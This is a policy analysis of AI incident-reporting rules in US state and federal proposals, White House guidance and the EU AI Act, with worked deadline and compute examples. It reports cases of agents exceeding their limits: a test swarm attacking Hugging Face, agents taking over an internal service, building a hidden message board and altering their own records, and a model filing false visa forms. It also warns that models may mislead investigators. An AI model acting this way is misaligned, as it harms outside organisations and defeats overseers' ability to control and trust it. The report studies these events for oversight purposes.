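All of these laws focus on the companies that train the largest models. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about smaller models, though legislators wrote in the law that these models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because he thought rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold.

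In a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University responding to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang argue that the problem already exists. They note that the compute used to train a model does not show what an agent built on it can do. They would judge risk by how independently the agent works, where people use it and which tools it can operate. About half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. A small model with access to a company's payment system could do more immediate damage than a much larger one in a chat window.

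Developers of open-weight models also have no dependable way to see what goes wrong once people can run the models on their own machines. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the businesses that use agents. SB 53 requires only frontier developers to report, so if a business built an agent on a frontier model and the agent caused harm, the law would not require the business to tell the state or the developer.

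The case for broader reporting requirements is strong, but they could heavily burden both regulators and those filing. Meta's agent system, Muse, reached more than four million users soon after its release in September. If one user in 10,000 had a reportable incident each year, Muse alone would generate 400 reports. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September. Many reports would also come from small businesses with no safety staff and little idea whether a fault lay in the model, the software around it or their own instructions.

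Matias and Zhang acknowledge that reporting needs to become cheaper and propose shared infrastructure to achieve this, along with standards for describing incidents and handling conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead the people who test them or investigate incidents, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. A small business that asked its agent what had gone wrong might pass on a false explanation.

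States could limit the burden by requiring reports only when an agent acts without authorisation on somebody else's live systems, whatever the size of its model. That would cover the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach but leave out most everyday errors. It would work poorly for deliberate misuse, since someone who releases a self-spreading worm will not report it. In those cases, the victims and the companies hosting their systems are better sources. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, but the state would have to widen its definition of an incident and commit staff to reading the reports.

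## Federal proposals for incident reporting in the United States

No federal law gives AI developers a general duty to disclose that a model has behaved dangerously, though existing laws cover some of these events. Public companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but an alarming incident may matter little to shareholders. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and will have this duty once it lists. Data-breach laws, most of them state laws, apply when somebody gains access to personal information. They would not have covered the visa applications, which do not seem to have exposed anyone's data. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report large training runs but not incidents.

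Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a wider duty to report incidents. The White House has been building its own reporting system since October, without waiting for Congress to pass legislation.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The text is dated 23 June, four days before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its first alert about the swarm.

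The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to decide which models and developers to cover, using "capability or other thresholds". The bill itself sets no compute threshold. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model would also be covered if its changes pushed the model over the threshold. A capability test is less likely to go out of date than a fixed number of operations, but developers sometimes learn what a model can do only when it does something alarming.

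A covered developer would have seven days to report to Commerce after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of these has occurred:

- a model shows signs of trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- somebody steals the model's weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model itself seems to be trying to transfer them;
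- a model has capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, and the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- one of the above nearly happened, would have been seriously dangerous, and failed to happen only through luck.

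Commerce could add to the list. All of these count even if nobody is hurt, which is the biggest difference from California's SB 53. The exception for tests applies only if an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour was the sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly once deployed.

The items about capabilities will be the hardest to apply. An attack happens on a particular day, but a company usually becomes aware of a capability over many tests, so it is unclear when the seven days would start.

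The near-miss rule is unusual because it excludes events that the developer's safeguards stopped. The drafters may have reasoned that such events need no report if the safeguard worked. The bill still covers some of them, because it makes attempts to gain unauthorised access reportable, and an agent stopped by a network block may have made such an attempt.

If a report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. For other reports, it would have 30 days. The bill also directs Commerce to set a separate, faster deadline for developers when a risk is imminent or ongoing, but leaves the length to the department.

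Moran's bill includes a strong safe harbour. Nobody could use a report in court or in an administrative proceeding against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalise that developer. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could still prove their case with information they obtained independently, so the bill, like the aviation rules, protects the report more than the conduct it describes. The ban on using reports "to regulate" is more questionable, because agencies could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and a developer could dispute at length whether a new restriction on it was prevention or regulation.

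The penalty for not reporting is up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. If the law had covered the model behind the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had reported to Commerce on the day it emailed the Australian agency, the report would have been 22 days late, counting from 12 August with a due date of 19 August. The maximum penalty would have been $44 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

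### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the much longer *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI said its models were the source of the Hugging Face attack. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has posted the text on her website, which suggests some support in both parties.

The bill sorts companies into tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the ones below it.

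| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report on each new model it deploys |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an independent auditor every year; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register with Commerce |
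| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

(The compute threshold appears in the text as "10✖26", evidently a typesetting error.) A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier. One that spent $20 billion on models for its own use and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need an auditor, although internal models have caused some of the most worrying incidents so far.

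The four kinds of critical safety incident in Obernolte's bill come almost word for word from SB 53, but the items on model weights and loss of control no longer require death or injury. Any loss of control of a frontier model would therefore be reportable. The bill does not define "loss of control", so regulators or the courts would have to decide whether the term covers an agent that visits a single prohibited website.

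Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour period starts when the company "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This wording is better than Moran's for a case like OpenAI's. In early July, OpenAI's responders knew that somebody had taken over an internal service, and other staff knew about a message board used by agents. A company in that position could truthfully say that nobody had yet formed the belief, but it would have more trouble claiming that it lacked the facts.

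The two bills differ in several other ways.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a threshold that Commerce sets | More than 10^26 operations |
| Usual deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Near misses | Yes, if only luck prevented harm | No |
| Dangerous capabilities without an incident | Yes | Not as incidents |
| Limits on using an incident report against the company | Broad | None comparable |
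| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| State reporting laws | Stay in force | Largely displaced |

Neither bill would reliably record how long incidents take to detect. Moran's requires reports to give the date the developer discovered the problem but not the date it happened, and Obernolte's requires the date it happened but not the date of discovery. The Commerce Department could ask for the missing date under either bill, and it should, because slow detection caused most of the delay in the Medicare and police-tip cases.

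### Licensed verification organisations

Under Obernolte's bill, an auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A verification organisation would judge whether a very large developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. It would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. It would also have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Commerce could order an extra assessment after a serious incident.

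These powers would fix several weaknesses of the METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI. The licensed organisation would have a right to access the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, and its report would have to describe any material limits on that access. A company could not simply decline to invite the organisation back, though the company could presumably hire a different licensed one.

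The standard of adequacy is harder to defend. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. No accepted method exists for this calculation. Suppose a company estimated that a model would produce $500 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 6%, the expected loss would be $600 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart.

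The bill requires verification organisations to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Commerce could revoke an organisation's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill also makes these organisations immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few organisations might accept the work without that immunity, but it would leave the loss of a licence as almost the only serious consequence of a careless assessment.

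Verification would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have a year after the first suitable organisation got its licence, and the first report could take another six months. These periods add up to about two years, plus the time needed to approve an applicant.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act sooner in an emergency by suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and could lapse sooner if the company asked for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. An incident report could therefore lead directly to a suspension, which would give officials a reason to read reports quickly but could also make companies more cautious in how they word them.

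### State laws and the status of the bills

Obernolte's bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. The bill would solve the duplication problem in California, New York and Illinois, and would probably also end California's attempt to extend its own reporting law.

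The federal bill would preempt state reporting requirements for more kinds of incidents than it would itself require developers to report. The preemption covers safety incidents involving any AI model, and failures of safety measures that would not in themselves count as a loss of control. States could not require developers to report these events, and neither would the federal bill. Developers working below 10^26 operations would therefore have no incident reporting duty. Commerce could raise this compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

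Moran's bill leaves state reporting laws alone, so a developer could owe four reports on one incident from 2027.

Neither bill has become law. The published copies have blanks where the bill number and committee should be, and both bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Congress was still gathering evidence late in the year. In testimony to two House subcommittees, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) asked Congress to lead in strengthening the institutions that deal with AI-enabled cyber risk.

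Even if Congress had passed both proposals immediately, they would have come too late for the summer's events. Commerce could have taken until 20 December to finish the thresholds in Moran's proposal and until 18 January 2027 to open the reporting channel in Obernolte's.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its job is to carry out an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

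After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications on 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, the force held its first formal meeting a few days later and assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

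The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can't fine a company for staying silent. Its influence comes from other government powers. Michael has said he would use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

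That threat could work, because a developer with foreign customers has a lot to lose from export controls. But a company would struggle to tell what it must do to avoid them. "Immediately" could mean after the event, after detection or after somebody confirms the cause, and in the Medicare case those dates were weeks apart. There is also no fine for a company to challenge and no fixed deadline that it can show it met. The force has since urged agencies to be more lenient with companies that report, but neither this incentive nor the threat would bind the next administration.

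### The voluntary practices

The day after the force gave Michael his assignment, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The ten practices are voluntary, but they are the most detailed federal text on what a company should do when it loses control of an agent.

The agencies' definition of a control incident covers breaches of "explicit or implicit" limits on an agent. Because implicit limits count, a company can't defend a breach by arguing that nobody had told the agent not to do something. An incident also counts even if the operator was partly to blame. The agencies' examples include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error."

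An event counts as a near miss if it carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Unlike Moran's bill, this definition includes events that the developer's safeguards stopped. The agencies value near misses because these events expose weak points in the safeguards.

The exclusion of actions directed by an adversary covers prompt injection and also models in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden malicious behaviour. It exists because companies protect themselves differently against attackers and against their own agents. But the victim often can't tell whether an adversary directed the action. Hugging Face at first suspected an attacker, which would have made the event an ordinary cyberattack. The classification changed on 20 July, even though the event itself was the same. A reporting form should therefore let companies file first and classify later. Michael's process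 could help because it is supposed to cover hacks and breaches as well.

The agent's actions must also be "significant", but the agencies have not decided how serious an action must be to count, and they list severity scores as future work. The guidance says that an incident may or may not affect an outside party. NSA (2026) made this slightly less clear in a press release on 20 October that described control incidents as having "real-world impacts". A company that relied on the press release could decide that a message board inside its own systems did not qualify as a control incident.

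The practices, as Hoefer summarises them, call for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes and write after-action reports. They also call for companies to strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. OpenAI's experience in July supports much of this list. Its cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, before responders understood why an internal service had failed, and agents set up a new message board the next day. Agents also altered some of their own records, so tamper-resistant logs would have made the evidence more reliable.

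The guidance is meant for anyone who trains or evaluates highly capable agents, including outside evaluators such as Irregular, while both House bills put the reporting duty on developers. The guidance also treats telling affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as separate practices. Under either bill, a developer could report a break-in by its agent to Commerce on time and never tell the affected organisation. In the Medicare case, Commerce might have known in August, before Services Australia received the email.

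Further federal guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### Two events under four sets of rules

The table shows how each text would have applied to the swarm that attacked Hugging Face from a test environment and to the visa applications if the text had been in force and had covered the models.

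| | Swarm in a test | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Very probably reportable | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable, as loss of control | Probably not reportable |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident | Control incident, if "significant" |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Yes | Yes |

Moran's bill would cover the swarm because the agents gained unauthorised access and bypassed safeguards. The bill's exception for tests seems not to apply, because attacking a real company was not part of the test and some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI might still have tried to use the exception, since the test was designed to elicit hacking.

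The report's deadline depends on what counts as reportable. If the message board that staff identified on 27 June had qualified, the seven days would have ended on 4 July, a week before the attack. If the duty had begun only on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 27 July, six days after OpenAI told the public.

The visa applications are harder to fit into either bill. The State Department's form was open to anyone, so the model arguably did not gain unauthorised access. It also was not resisting its operator, but trying to finish an assignment in a place where it should not have been. That is enough under the federal guidance. A company could still dispute whether 20 incomplete forms were "significant", but officials would probably want to know about false submissions to a live government system.

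The voluntary guidance covers both events, but the bills with penalties clearly cover only the more dramatic one. This may be tolerable if companies follow the guidance. Anthropic reported the visa applications before any rule required it to.

### How wide the duty should be

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favours confidential disclosure to the federal government. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, and some details of an incident would help attackers. The strongest objection is that outsiders have caught things that companies did not disclose. Researchers made the German wiki case public, which let other site owners check their own pages. A confidential report would not have warned them. Publishing a short notice while keeping the technical details secret would largely answer this objection, but neither bill requires such a notice for each incident.

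Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long criticised broad AI regulation, argues for a narrow reporting duty. One reason to prefer this is the number of reports a broad duty could produce. Moran's bill, for example, sets no minimum severity for an attempt to get round a safeguard. If a company ran a billion agent tasks and one in a million included such an attempt, it would have to write 1,000 reports and officials would have to read them. Yet a narrow duty can easily exclude important events. California limited its duty largely to death, injury and catastrophe, and state officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell outside it. Congress could instead narrow the duty by type of conduct, for example by requiring reports when an agent acts without permission on systems that its operator doesn't control, and leaving minor attempts to periodic summaries.

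Satya Thallam, another policy analyst, attributes the failures to faulty test environments. That explanation fits several of them. Irregular connected Gemini to the internet by mistake, Anthropic misconfigured some of its own tests, and the practice visa form did not load. In his view, the remedy is better engineering, and a law about rogue models would address the wrong problem.

But a faulty environment explains how an agent could reach a real target, not why it kept going. Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real, while hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on a company outside their test. Under the federal guidance, developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Customers will make configuration mistakes too, and they usually have fewer security staff than frontier developers. If Thallam is right about most cases, root-cause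 reports would be the best way to establish it, since outsiders now mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would build a national standard from the rules that states share. Companies would not have to wait for Congress, and the requirements would stay fairly uniform. But those rules share California's definition of an incident, so a national standard copied from them would leave it unclear whether OpenAI had to report its own agents' attack. Obernolte's bill removes the injury requirement that caused much of that uncertainty, but it would stop states from going further if the federal definition also proves too narrow.

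## The EU AI Act: incident reports and a compute threshold in one law

Congress had passed neither bill by late 2026, but the EU already had a law, the AI Act, under which the amount of compute used to train a model largely determines whether its provider must report serious incidents. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

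### Who has to report

The reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add two more thresholds.

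| Amount of compute | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text | The model usually counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | The provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from cyberattacks and report serious incidents |
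| More than a third of the original model's training compute, when another company modifies the model | That company usually becomes the provider of the modified model |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before pre-training starts. A run that reaches 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days passes the threshold on the third day. Without an early estimate, the company could wait until then, take the full two weeks, and notify on day 17, with almost a fifth of the run complete. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it.

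The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. This argument should get easier to make over time for models just above the threshold, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to exempt.

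The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation is useful for small models that turn out to be unusually capable. But the extra duties start only when the provider is notified of the decision, so if an incident were the first sign of a problem, the provider would not have had to report it.

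The public cannot easily check which models the Commission has on file. The European Commission's official page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells companies to send notifications and incident reports through a confidential platform. The page does not name any models that companies have notified the Commission about or that the Commission has designated.

### What to count

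As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the cost of generating all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests;
- experiments that helped only by teaching its staff something;
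- auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learned from, a technique called distillation.

The exclusion for distillation could leave out most of the compute behind a capable model. A larger model with a trillion parameters would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, and training a 100-billion-parameter model on them would take another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, even if the larger model had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

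The one-third rule for modified models can also produce surprising results. Suppose company A trains a trillion-parameter model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and company B then trains it further on 10 trillion tokens of its own:

6 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

B's additional training used less than a third of the original compute, or 10^26 FLOP, so B does not become a provider. It has no duty to notify the Commission or report incidents, although the additional training used six times the compute threshold for a model trained from scratch. B would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to exceed a third of the original compute.

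The answer changes if B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. B's training used 18 times that amount, so B becomes the provider of the modified model and must notify the Commission. B would therefore have legal duties because A kept its compute secret, and a good public estimate of A's compute could remove them.

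Under the usual test, a modified model can also pass the threshold without either company having to notify the Commission. If A had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and B had added 2.5 × 10^24, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, but B would have added less than a third of A's compute. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative and could decide otherwise in a particular case. It expects few modifications to reach the one-third limit for now.

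### Serious incidents and deadlines

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible fixes. The definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
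- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four require an actual consequence, so a near miss does not qualify. But the definition is broader than California's in that serious harm to property can count even if the damage is far less than $1 billion.

The Act does not specify how many days "undue delay" means, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. This voluntary code gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The table combines the code's deadlines, as listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, with the facts of the Hugging Face attack.

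| Type of harm | First report due within | Did the attack cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Probably |
| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Doubtful |

A company must update its report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The first report should cover the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities, as far as the company knows them. The company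 can add a root-cause analysis later, along with any related patterns, which may include data on near misses.

This is much more than the four items on California's form, and it would give officials a reasonable basis for follow-up questions. But act legal's list, like Obernolte's bill, omits the date the company discovered the incident. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may encourage companies to file in doubtful cases.

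### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

The simplest argument that the attack falls outside the Act is that it caused none of the four harms in the definition. Fischer and Presta consider this arguable. The closest fit is serious harm to property. Under a separate regime, providers of high-risk AI systems will report to national authorities. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the criteria in the draft guidance for that regime include the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage. By those criteria, a break-in that the victim contained within three days would probably not qualify as serious harm to property.

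Another argument relies on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the rules apply when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The test is hard to call contained once the agent was inside another company's servers, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test either.

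If the exemption applies, it weakens both tools. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before they go on the market. OpenAI says it never meant to release the research model that ran about 95% of the attackers. It could argue that it had no duty to notify the Commission of that model, whatever its training compute, or to report what the model did. California's threshold, by contrast, also applies to models that a company never sells.

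The Commission has a better argument based on the remaining attackers, roughly 35 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on sale. Nothing in Article 55 suggests that a provider can ignore an incident because another model carried out most of the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. An identical attack by the research model alone would be much harder to bring under the Act.

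The Commission could try two other routes. First, its guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. Second, they treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so if the research model shared a pre-training run with a model already on sale, the Commission could regard it as part of that model's life cycle.

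The Commission takes a broad view of harm. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control. The wording most clearly describes attacks on a model or its developer, but the Commission justifies its view partly by citing the duty to reduce systemic risks, which include a model attacking others. The agents' takeover of an internal service at OpenAI may fit the wording even better than the break-in at Hugging Face.

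The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Still, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that cybersecurity breaches don't count, because it signed a code that sets a deadline for reporting them. The case for a duty to report seems stronger than the case against it.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quoted Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both statements could be true, since a confidential notice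 to the Commission might not reach members of parliament.

If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July. The five days would have ended on 25 July if counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, so a full report by 21 July would have been on time. They would have ended on 10 July, the day before the attack began, if counted from 5 July, when responders found the damage to OpenAI's own internal service.

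It is less clear whether OpenAI filed a formal report about the German wiki. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported in early September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed such a filing. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier's quoted remarks do not settle the question, because he referred only to "the incident report", which could mean the one about Hugging Face. He would not give a filing date.

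Euractiv described another case, in which independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

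Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. That reading is defensible for RubyGems and the wiki, because nobody has shown that either incident caused one of the four listed harms. But it leaves the AI Office dependent on outside researchers to find out that a company's agents are misbehaving on other people's websites.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office therefore seems to have a working list of these providers, though no list is public.

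The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerns Hugging Face, while Anthropic's concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

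It is unclear what the AI Office found lacking. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of. These topics go well beyond the events of July, so the AI Office may have wanted to know whether something similar could happen again, which even a thorough report on one incident might not show.

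The investigation has not yet led to any publicly known finding or fine. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November, mention only that the AI Office had opened it. A slow start would be normal. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

The AI Office can demand documents, require access to source code, and test a model or have independent experts test it. It can order a company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, withdraw a model from the market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers and notes that the Commission imposes fines directly, without going through 27 national regulators. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company,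 the maximum would be more than €9 billion.

OpenAI may be at more risk from its answers to the Commission than from the attack. The attack happened before the Commission could impose fines, but under the guidelines, the Commission will fine companies that are still not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers is a separate offence. The Commission could therefore fine a company for withholding information even if the research exemption covered the original incident.

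Politics may make the Commission cautious about enforcing the Act. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke a similar response.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that its resources did not match its tasks, and the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission is expanding the office. The Commission has also opened tools for whistleblowers and complaints, which could reveal incidents that companies decided not to report but would also give staff more submissions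 to review.

The Code's follow-up reports alone could keep such a unit busy. If companies had 20 unresolved incidents at any time and updated each report every four weeks, the office would receive 260 updates a year. The office could read that many, but checking them against companies' logs would take far longer. If it broadened the duty to cover incidents like those involving the wiki and RubyGems, it would need either more investigators or a quick way to decide which reports to investigate.

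## The 10^26 reporting rule in the United States and the limits of compute thresholds

The threshold of 10^26 operations in American laws and bills comes from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order created the first US requirement to report large training runs to the government, and it lasted less than 15 months.

### The 2023 order and what it collected

The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to describe their training activities, their security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, which are attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone with a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

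Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order applied to:

- models trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- clusters in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster of that speed would need about 100,000 chips that each run at 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days and 10^23 in 42 minutes. The biological threshold was probably so much lower because even a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

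On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president collect information about industries important to defence. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) emphasised that developers now had to share their safety test results. Kolt and colleagues noted that the executive order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain.

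The public does not know what the companies answered. The Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence.

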